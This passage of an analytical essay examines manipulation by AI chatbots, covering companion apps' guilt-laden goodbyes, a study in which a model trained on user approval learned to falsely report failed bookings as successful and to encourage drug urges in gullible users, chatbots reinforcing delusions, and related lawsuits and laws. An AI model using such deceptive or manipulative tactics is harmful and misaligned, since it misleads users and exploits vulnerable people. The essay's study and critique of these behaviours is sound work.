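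Tarsney bases the test on the person's own considered view rather than the truth, because a system that aimed to make people believe and do the right thing might lie to them for their own good. But under this test, if Owen would choose on reflection to take his tablets, using guilt or even a lie to get him to take them still isn't manipulative with respect to that choice, although the lie may be deceptive about something else.

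| Account | Needs an intending manipulator? | "You're leaving already?" | Praising the dearer item | Guilt about tablets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Yes | Only if someone intended it and Owen doesn't see how it works on him | Yes, if the shop intended it and hid its reason | No, because it is open |
| Noggle | Yes | Yes, if someone meant to make him feel undue guilt or act against his better judgement | Yes, if someone meant to mislead her | Only if someone meant to induce excessive guilt |
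| Klenk | No, a function is enough | Yes, if the line is there to keep him talking | Yes, even if the item is better | Yes, if the assistant uses guilt only because it works |
| Tarsney | No | Yes, if he would rather have gone to bed | Yes, if she would have chosen the cheaper one on reflection | No, if he would choose to take them |

Klenk's question of why a line is there seems the most useful for a company, because the company's instructions, training records and experiments can help answer it. Tarsney's test is better for measuring the damage.

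Klenk's verdict on the tablets is also the most convincing. Making Owen feel guilty is manipulative even though it may do him good. Many philosophers think manipulation is always a reason against an action but that stronger reasons can outweigh it, and preventing a stroke is a strong reason. But the assistant had a better option, which was to tell Owen that he had missed four doses, explain the risk and ask what was putting him off. If the tablets were making him dizzy, his doctor would need to know, and a patient who feels guilty may not mention it. The objection would be weaker if Owen had knowingly chosen a strict assistant, though Klenk leaves open whether consent makes manipulation permissible.

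### Saying goodbye to a companion

Robin's question is a real tactic. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six popular companion apps respond when users say goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations with each app, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before sending a farewell. Two of the researchers classified the replies to these farewells.

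Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and used no manipulative tactics. Including it lowers the overall rate to 31%. In about a third of the manipulative replies, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it claimed that the user's departure would hurt it, demanded an answer, hinted at something worth staying for, ignored the farewell, or described physically holding the user back.

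These rates apply only when people say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found that users did so in 11.5% to 23.2% of real conversations with three chatbots, including Flourish. If users of the other five apps said goodbye as often, the tactics would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations. But people said goodbye more often in longer conversations, so the most engaged users would encounter the tactics most often.

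To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a prewritten farewell. Jessie gave them one of six randomly assigned replies, and they could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A plea not to leave, because Jessie exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
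| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A wish to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The headline finding is that such replies raise engagement by up to 14 times. This figure appears to refer to messages, although the increase seems to be nearly 16 times based on the averages. Time spent rose about sixfold, or by 82 seconds.

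The researchers' analysis suggested that people kept writing out of curiosity about the "one more thing" or, with the other tactics, out of anger, rather than enjoyment. Anger made people write more but not stay longer. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three quarters, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

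Guilt didn't explain the effect either. De Freitas has since proposed that a companion's apparent distress works by triggering people's urge to look after others. If so, distress should work better on people who are already attached to the companion. Fifteen minutes with Jessie is too short to test this, and Owen, after months with Robin, might react differently. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" tactic worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so at least that tactic doesn't depend on a bond.

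Companies might drop the tactics if users left because of them. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated it. They found every tactic more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The arm-grabbing and the plea also made them more inclined to quit the app, but "You're leaving already?" and "one more thing" didn't. Since the tactic that held people longest was among those that didn't make them more inclined to quit, market pressure would probably remove only the clumsiest lines.

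These participants were paid strangers who hadn't chosen when to leave, so the experiments don't show how regular users behave. The study of the apps also can't show whether anyone designed the lines. They could come from the dramatic characters some companions play, or from training on fiction, which has many scenes in which someone begs a lover not to go. But Flourish used none of the tactics in 200 goodbyes, which suggests that a company can avoid them.

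### How approval can train manipulation

Companies can also produce manipulative chatbots by accident, by training them on users' reactions. The basic process is a loop:

1. The model talks to many users.
2. Some of them give its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
3. Training makes replies like the approved ones more probable and replies like the rejected ones less probable.
4. The changed model talks to users again.

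A model trained on user approval can learn to manipulate people without being told to. Approval is only a rough measure of good service, and when the two differ, the training rewards approval. The model may produce a manipulative reply by chance, and if users like it, similar replies become more common after the next round of training.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models simulated the users and their ratings. In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to disapprove when the model reported the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model was telling users that the booking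 had gone through, or trying to talk them out of the trip. Sunny's false report about Nadia's complaint could have arisen in the same way.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs. Only 2% of these users were "gameable", meaning they would approve if the chatbot encouraged the urge. Their background notes described them as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage these users while giving everyone else sensible advice.

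A hypothetical example shows why training favours this. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are gameable, and sensible advice pleases 20% of them and 80% of the other users. Suppose also that encouragement pleases 90% of the gameable users and 10% of the others.

| What the model does | Approvals from the 980 | Approvals from the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone sensibly | 784 | 4 | 788 |
| Encourages everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
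| Encourages only the gameable users | 784 | 18 | 802 |

The model gets the most approval by telling the two groups apart. The company would see approval rise from 78.8% to 80.2%, which looks like a small improvement in quality.

Standard tests might not correct that impression. Williams and colleagues found that their harmful models often scored no worse than before on tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety training improved some test scores but did little to stop the behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying, but the model learned instead to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

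The main limitation is that the users were simulated. The researchers also acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic, and the models were small ones from 2024. But later evidence suggests that the incentive is real. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. An update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had given too much weight to users' ratings, and it showed that those ratings can affect a major product.

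This doesn't mean that every model trained on approval will manipulate people. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, goes too far in describing deception as inevitable when a sufficiently capable system has an incentive and the right trigger, because developers choose the incentives and can test for the results. They have also known about the problem for some time. A company that now trains on users' approval without checking how its model treats the most suggestible 2% is indifferent in just the way Klenk describes, even if it doesn't intend to manipulate them.

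### Advertising inside chatbots

Advertising gives companies a more direct reason to steer a conversation. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would label the advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. It also said it would keep them away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. That month, Anthropic said Claude would remain free of advertising.

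A labelled advertisement below an answer is not hidden influence, but the company still gains from longer conversations. An advertisement inside an answer is more worrying because the user has asked for advice and gets a sales pitch in the same voice. In 2024, Brian Tang and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot with no advertisements, with labelled ones, or with unlabelled ones worked into its replies. People had trouble noticing the advertisements and rated the replies with unlabelled ones more highly. When they learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive. The experiment mainly measured people's impressions, so it does not show how much such advertisements sell.

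In a 1997 book cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence that critics of advertising vastly exaggerate its power. But unlike a poster, a conversational AI can ask people what is troubling them. In 2019 Susser and colleagues imagined banks using personal data to advertise high-interest loans to financially desperate people. Sunny didn't have to infer that Nadia was desperate, because she told it so.

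A label may not solve this. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* points out that influence built into suggestions and default settings is harder to spot than a trick in a menu, and proposes adding friction to protect users. Tarsney suggests requiring AI-generated content to include a record of the instructions used to produce it. Nadia would have learned more from Sunny's instructions than from the word "sponsored".

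### What Article 5 forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans certain uses of AI outright. Two of the bans concern manipulation:

- One covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", to distort people's behaviour.
- The other covers systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

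To establish a breach of the first ban, an authority would have to prove that the system used such a technique, and that its objective or effect was to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It would also have to prove that the person therefore took a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. The second ban requires proof of the vulnerability and its exploitation, a material distortion of behaviour, and the same level of harm. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

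Because of the words "or effect", an authority need not prove that anyone wanted to distort behaviour. While the Act was a draft, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed defining deception as an intentional act by the AI system, which would have been very hard to prove. The final text keeps the word "purposefully", but in its February 2025 guidelines the European Commission interprets it broadly, to include systems that learned manipulative techniques from their training data or by gaming human feedback, even if the company never intended it. Williams and colleagues' booking model could therefore fall under the ban if it did enough harm.

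The harm requirement will exclude most cases. Losing twenty minutes of an evening, as Owen did, is not significant harm, although months of lost sleep might be. Spending €250 on a vacuum cleaner is not significant harm either, and the Act's preamble says that common, lawful advertising is not in itself a forbidden practice. Nadia's loan is more likely to qualify, because the harm is financial and Sunny took advantage of her distress. But it would be hard to prove that she wouldn't have signed otherwise. The bank could compare customers who got Sunny's reassurance with similar customers who didn't, and may already have done so to find out what sells. EU law on unfair commercial practices sets a lower threshold, because it doesn't require significant harm.

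### Whether people do the same

Manipulation is common in everyday conversation. Hosts say "You're leaving already?" to departing guests, and salespeople praise the more expensive item. Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation is "not even typically bad", because much of it soothes insecurities and smooths over awkward moments. If people tolerate it from each other, it may seem odd to forbid chatbots from doing it.

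Part of the answer is that a host who says these words sincerely gives her guest a reason to stay, which is that she enjoys the guest's company. Robin's question gives Owen no such reason, because there is almost certainly nobody there who wants him to stay. A host also has limits, since she gets tired, has to get up in the morning, and risks losing a friend if she does this every time.

Tarsney adds that people can tolerate mild manipulation from each other because they are roughly equal in ability and have learned what to expect. People know that advertisers and lawyers exaggerate, and allow for it. They have had much less practice with chatbots, and one company can test a thousand ways of delaying a goodbye on millions of users. Akbulut and colleagues warn that trusting a humanlike system, or becoming attached to it, can make people more vulnerable to manipulation. The polite replies to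 Jessie suggest that people are polite even when the other side has no feelings to hurt.

The objection holds for small things, though. A chatbot that thanks someone for an interesting question or softens bad news is doing what a tactful colleague does, and a rule against every non-rational influence would ban both. The objection also depends on the assumption that people are entitled to do whatever they get away with. A friend who grabbed Owen's arm whenever he tried to leave, or a nurse who earned a commission on Owen's tablets and used his sister to make him feel guilty, would be behaving badly too.

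## Duties to children and people in crisis, and who is answerable

A company may owe some of its users more than just not manipulating them. Suppose that at four one morning, after an hour of talking about Ruth, Owen writes to Robin that he doesn't see much point in going on. He may not have told anyone else. A video service would never receive such a message, but Robin's makers now have it on their servers, and Robin is about to reply to it.

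### Counsellors, teachers and chatbots

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care not to cause someone foreseeable harm. English and American law doesn't usually oblige people to rescue strangers, so a passenger who overheard Owen say the same thing on a train could legally ignore it. A counsellor would be legally obliged to respond, because the counsellor has invited Owen to confide, knows he will give the answer unusual weight, and can help with little effort.

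The same is true of a companion app. Robin asks Owen about his evenings, its replies affect him, and it can show him a helpline number immediately. Teachers owe pupils extra care because children are worse at judging what adults tell them and their parents aren't in the room. A 13-year-old talking to a chatbot in her bedroom is in a similar position, although her parents have probably at least met her teacher.

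A counsellor also has training, can see the client's face and knows the client's name. These differences limit what anyone can expect of a chatbot, but they don't remove the duty. If a company's software already scans messages for other purposes, the fact that no employee has read Owen's message is a weak excuse for not knowing about it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports a complaint alleging that OpenAI automatically blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

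How much a company owes should depend on what it invited. Nadia's bank is not her counsellor, and it owes her less than Robin's makers owe Owen. But Sunny asked how she was coping, so the bank can't treat her answer about depression as outside its responsibility.

### Privacy, false alarms and unwanted help

A duty to intervene could discourage people from confiding. If Owen believed his message might bring the police to his door, he might not send it, and then nobody could help him.

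Software that looks for suicidal users can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that in a given week 1,500 of a million users express an intention to end their lives, about the rate OpenAI has reported. Software that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would raise 1,350 correct alarms and 9,985 false ones. Nearly nine alarms in ten would be false, some set off by novelists, nurses and people quoting songs.

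Some people also want no intervention. An adult who wants to talk about dark thoughts may feel dismissed if the chatbot keeps giving them a crisis line number.

These are good objections to calling the police automatically, but they don't rule out other responses. Robin can ask Owen directly whether he is thinking of ending his life, and if he isn't, he has only had to answer one awkward question. Robin can also drop any role-play, refuse to give dangerous information and offer a helpline while continuing to talk. A trained employee could review the few conversations that suggest immediate danger. The company could also ask Owen beforehand whether it may alert his sister. OpenAI introduced an option of this kind for adults in 2026. Children need a different default, in which the company usually tells a parent about serious danger unless the child is afraid of that parent.

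It is harder to say what a company owes people outside the conversation. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Several lawsuits now raise a similar question about chatbots:

- In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The estates of both are suing OpenAI. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, one suit alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. A federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the case brought for Soelberg's estate, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports.
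- A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's answer that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.
- In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His former girlfriend had sued, saying that the chatbot fuelled his delusions about her.

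The woman in the last case had told the company about a particular man, so a duty to act is easier to defend there than a duty to spot one dangerous user among a billion.

### How a long conversation can reinforce a delusion

The press often writes of "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis, and most of the reported cases involve delusions without the other symptoms of psychosis. The likely process combines several features of chatbots that are harmless in most conversations:

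1. Someone who is isolated, excited or short of sleep brings up an unusual idea, often as a tentative question.
2. The model treats the idea as interesting, because its training rewarded agreement and encouragement.
3. The person develops the idea, and the software feeds the whole exchange back to the model each time. After 200 pages in which a genius and an assistant make discoveries together, the most natural continuation is another discovery.
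4. The person asks whether any of this is real. The model answers from inside the same text and says yes, and the person takes this as a second opinion.
5. Friends who express doubt start to seem ignorant or hostile, so the person talks to them less. If the product has a memory, a new chat may begin where the old one stopped.

Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, went through something very like this in May 2025. According to the *New York Times*, he spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT, which convinced him that they had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him. He began to recover when he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which hadn't seen the conversation and told him it was almost certainly wrong. But when the newspaper later had Gemini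 and Claude continue from the middle of his transcript, both went along with the idea. This is good evidence for the third step, though it comes from one transcript.

Brooks is now suing OpenAI. In a memorandum filed in the case and attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), he and other plaintiffs blame design features including persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms, increased sycophancy and constant availability. Persistent memory and increased sycophancy fit the steps above. It is for the courts to decide whether they amount to a legal defect.

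### Case reports, studies and numbers

Most of what psychiatrists know about chatbots and psychosis comes from case reports. In 2025 Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said he had treated 12 patients with psychosis-like symptoms linked to long chatbot use, most of them young adults with existing vulnerabilities. Colleagues at his university described a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. She had also slept very little and was taking prescribed stimulants.

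Such reports describe what happened to a patient, but they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. People who are becoming manic often talk a great deal, and a chatbot always responds. The delusion may therefore have caused the long conversations, or each may have made the other worse.

Few systematic studies exist so far. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, raised the possibility of chatbot-induced delusions in 2023. He and his colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. The true number is probably higher, since staff had no particular reason to ask about chatbots. Jared Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed about 391,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient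 in about a fifth of their messages, and such claims were more common in longer conversations. The study had no comparison group, so it can describe delusional spirals but can't show how often they happen.

The best figures on how often users show signs of crisis are OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT, published in October 2025. In a given week, 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these rates correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. If the rates haven't changed, user growth has since increased both numbers by half.

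These figures don't show that ChatGPT put anyone in danger. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with this many users will have many who are in crisis. The estimates also depend on OpenAI's own software for detecting rare events, so even a small error rate could change them substantially. Given these estimates, though, OpenAI can't claim that such conversations are unforeseeable.

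### How models respond in tests

In a 2025 study, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had first ranked the questions by risk. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions. At the next-highest risk level, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. A high rate isn't always bad, because refusing to discuss suicide can also harm people, but the differences suggest that the companies hadn't agreed on which questions their chatbots should answer directly.

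In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 later that year also found weaker performance in longer conversations. The model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of self-harm, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. When it took over partway through real conversations begun with older models, the figure was 70%. The preceding model, Opus 4.1, scored 56% and 36% on these two longer tests. The conversations differed in difficulty as well as length, so length can't explain the whole drop.

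Long conversations can make some models less safe, but not all. In 2026 Luke Nicholls and colleagues in New York and London simulated a user whose delusion grew over a long exchange. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to respond worse as the history built up, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 responded more carefully, apparently because the history contained more signs that something was wrong.

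The companies have since replaced these models, and there is less evidence on the newer products. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. In October, Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, said that some of its protections didn't work as intended and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults for now, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

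### Garcia and Raine

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of using Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Her complaint alleged that the chatbots drew him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

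In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would provide a remedy. Conway was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution. She also allowed the family to treat the app as a product in claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not in claims about the ideas it expressed. Character.AI and Google settled the case in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). Google, which licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders in 2024, says it played no role in developing the products.

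Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son Adam, who had died by suicide in April at 16. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for help with homework, and that it became his closest confidant, discouraged him from telling his family and gave him dangerous information. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. Their claims include wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

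OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer, it said that Adam had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that he got round its safeguards and broke its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The last claim, if true, also counts against OpenAI, because it means the chatbot repeated the standard advice while the conversations continued, and a school counsellor who did that would be expected to justify it.

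In February 2026 the Superior Court of California grouped the Raines' case with 11 others, against their wishes, and paused all of them until a judge could take charge. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the suits as an attempt to apply traditional product liability to a new technology. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, filed three more suits in October and expects them to join the group. One concerns a 15-year-old who allegedly had no history of mental health problems.

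### The states and a bankrupt company

On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer, and that the company misled them about its safety. According to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*, Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged minors to disclose personal information and sometimes discouraged them from sharing it with their parents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

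No jury has heard any of this. But the states have an advantage over the families, because the states' main claims fall under consumer protection law. A state that proves OpenAI misled people about safety doesn't also have to prove that a conversation caused a particular death. One difficulty is that all of the alleged incidents may predate the teenage version of ChatGPT, as the Associated Press points out.

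Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) lists the main allegations, which are that the company marketed the app as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material, and that it collected children's data without their parents' consent. The state wants $2,000 for each wilful violation. In October it filed a version of the complaint without the earlier redactions, which quotes chatbots apparently encouraging users to hurt themselves. Horwitz cautions that the circumstances of those chats are unclear and that the filing doesn't give every user's age. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, couldn't reproduce the behaviour, but the company had added safety measures since the 2025 conversations,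 so the test is weak evidence of what happened then.

Five days after that filing, Character Technologies asked for bankruptcy protection. It blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* puts its estimated debts at between $50 million and $100 million. A state's enforcement suit can usually continue during an American bankruptcy, but the state can't simply collect a fine ahead of other creditors. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company seeks to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows.

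Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia intervened in Character.AI's bankruptcy because of what users had confided. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) mentions private conversations about mental health and relationships. It also warns that a buyer could reverse the company's limits on minors because they are voluntary. According to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026), the draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions the attorneys general had asked for.

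Character.ai announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale includes adult users' accounts and chat histories, but not the accounts or data of under-18s. A new company may therefore soon hold what an adult confided to a character in 2024. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai hopes to complete it by the end of the month.

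### Companion chatbot laws

California's SB 243 and New York's AI companion law were the first U.S. laws to set rules for how companion chatbots respond to users in crisis. Both define a companion broadly enough that a general-purpose assistant with memory may qualify, but they exclude ordinary customer service bots.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
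| AI disclosure | When a reasonable person could think the chatbot was human, and always to known minors | To everyone at the start, at most once a day |
| Reminders | Every three hours to known minors, with a suggestion to take a break | Every three hours to everyone |
| Crisis rules | A published procedure to prevent suicide and self-harm content and refer people to crisis services | A procedure to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer people to crisis services |
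| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

California also requires reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images away from known minors. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

The reminders are the weaker part of both laws. Someone who talks to a companion for 40 minutes every night will never see the three-hour notice. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have also warned that reminding isolated people that their companion isn't human could deepen their distress. The crisis rules matter more, but they mostly require a referral. According to OpenAI, Adam Raine received more than 100 referrals, so a better law would also regulate what the chatbot does in the next message.

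Some newer rules go further. Washington State's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires hourly reminders for minors and bans manipulative techniques for keeping them talking. Illinois has banned AI therapy, though licensed professionals may use AI for support tasks. In December 2025 China proposed that a human take over whenever a user expressed an intention to commit suicide. The final measures, in force since 15 July 2026, still require providers to intervene when a user's life is in danger, and they forbid offering virtual partners or relatives to minors. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers disclosure but contains no crisis procedure.

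A ban for minors protects them only if the company knows which users are minors. California's duties apply to users the company *knows* are minors, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Checking everyone's identity would solve that problem, but adults would have to hand over documents before confiding in a chatbot. Estimating age from behaviour is less intrusive, and a company that is unsure could give the user the teenage version until they prove they are an adult. Some adults will find this insulting, but it is less harmful than treating a child as an adult.

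### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. Both tell the model to be honest and to avoid flattery, and Anthropic rules out even the white lies that most people consider polite. Claude may play a character, but it must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

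OpenAI tells its models to support people's ties to the rest of their lives and not to encourage isolation or emotional dependence on the assistant. Anthropic accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who wants working code may not want a programming lesson, but if someone relies on Claude for comfort, Claude should provide it and also show interest in whom else they can turn to. Anthropic's test is more precise, but it requires the model to guess what Owen would endorse, and his own answer may be unreliable at four in the morning.

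When someone is in crisis, OpenAI's models must not encourage or enable self-harm, and should respond with empathy and point the person to help. In October 2025 the company extended this guidance to users who show signs of delusion or mania. The model should acknowledge their feelings without confirming unfounded beliefs. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict it in many ways, but Anthropic doesn't let them stop it from giving basic safety information or referring people to emergency services when a life is at risk. So if Sunny ran on Claude, the bank could tell it to discuss only loans, but it should still direct Nadia to emergency help if she said her life was in danger.

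OpenAI and Anthropic differ most clearly on children. OpenAI allows users aged 13 and over and has separate rules for teenagers, while Anthropic requires users of its consumer app to be at least 18. Anthropic's choice avoids many hard cases, but some teenagers will lie about their age and others will use a worse service.

Both documents describe what the companies aim for in training, and the test results above show that models fall short of it. Neither gives Owen a right to sue, but a state can use published standards in court to compare what a company told the public with how its product behaved.

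### User, maker and deployer

The maker trains the model, and the deployer puts it in a product and writes its instructions. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, but a bank or a small companion app usually pays to use another company's model. Character.AI complicated this division further by letting users write characters that other users talk to.

A deployer can't pass the blame to its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal called this a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to pay. The ruling was right even if a chatbot can't make an assertion, because the airline chose to answer customers through one.

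The maker and the deployer should each bear blame according to what they control and what they know. If Robin's model is safe in short tests but starts to confirm delusions after 200 messages, and its maker knows this and tells nobody, the maker bears most of the blame. The deployer is mostly to blame if it instructs a sound model never to break character, so that the model stays in character when Owen says he wants to die. If the maker learns of that instruction and keeps selling the model, both are to blame.

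Users carry some responsibility too. An adult makes the company's job harder if he repeatedly tells a chatbot he is researching a novel so that it will give him something he knows it should withhold. But OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms is much weaker as a moral defence than it may be as a legal one, because the safeguards are there to protect teenagers and people in crisis, who can be expected to try to get round them.

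Suicide rarely has a single cause, and courts have often treated it as a person's own act, which breaks the causal link to anyone else's negligence. A company that made a death somewhat more likely can still be morally at fault, even if illness and grief contributed more. A careless deployer's fault also doesn't reduce that of a careless maker, although damages are a fixed sum to be divided between them.

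Families often struggle most with proof, because the company holds the logs and test results. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, should help. They treat software as a product, count medically recognised psychological harm as damage, and let courts order companies to disclose evidence. But a family that wins in court may collect little if the company has run out of money. Drivers have to carry insurance because the people they injure have no say in who hits them, and lawmakers could reasonably require companies that offer companionship to teenagers to carry it too.
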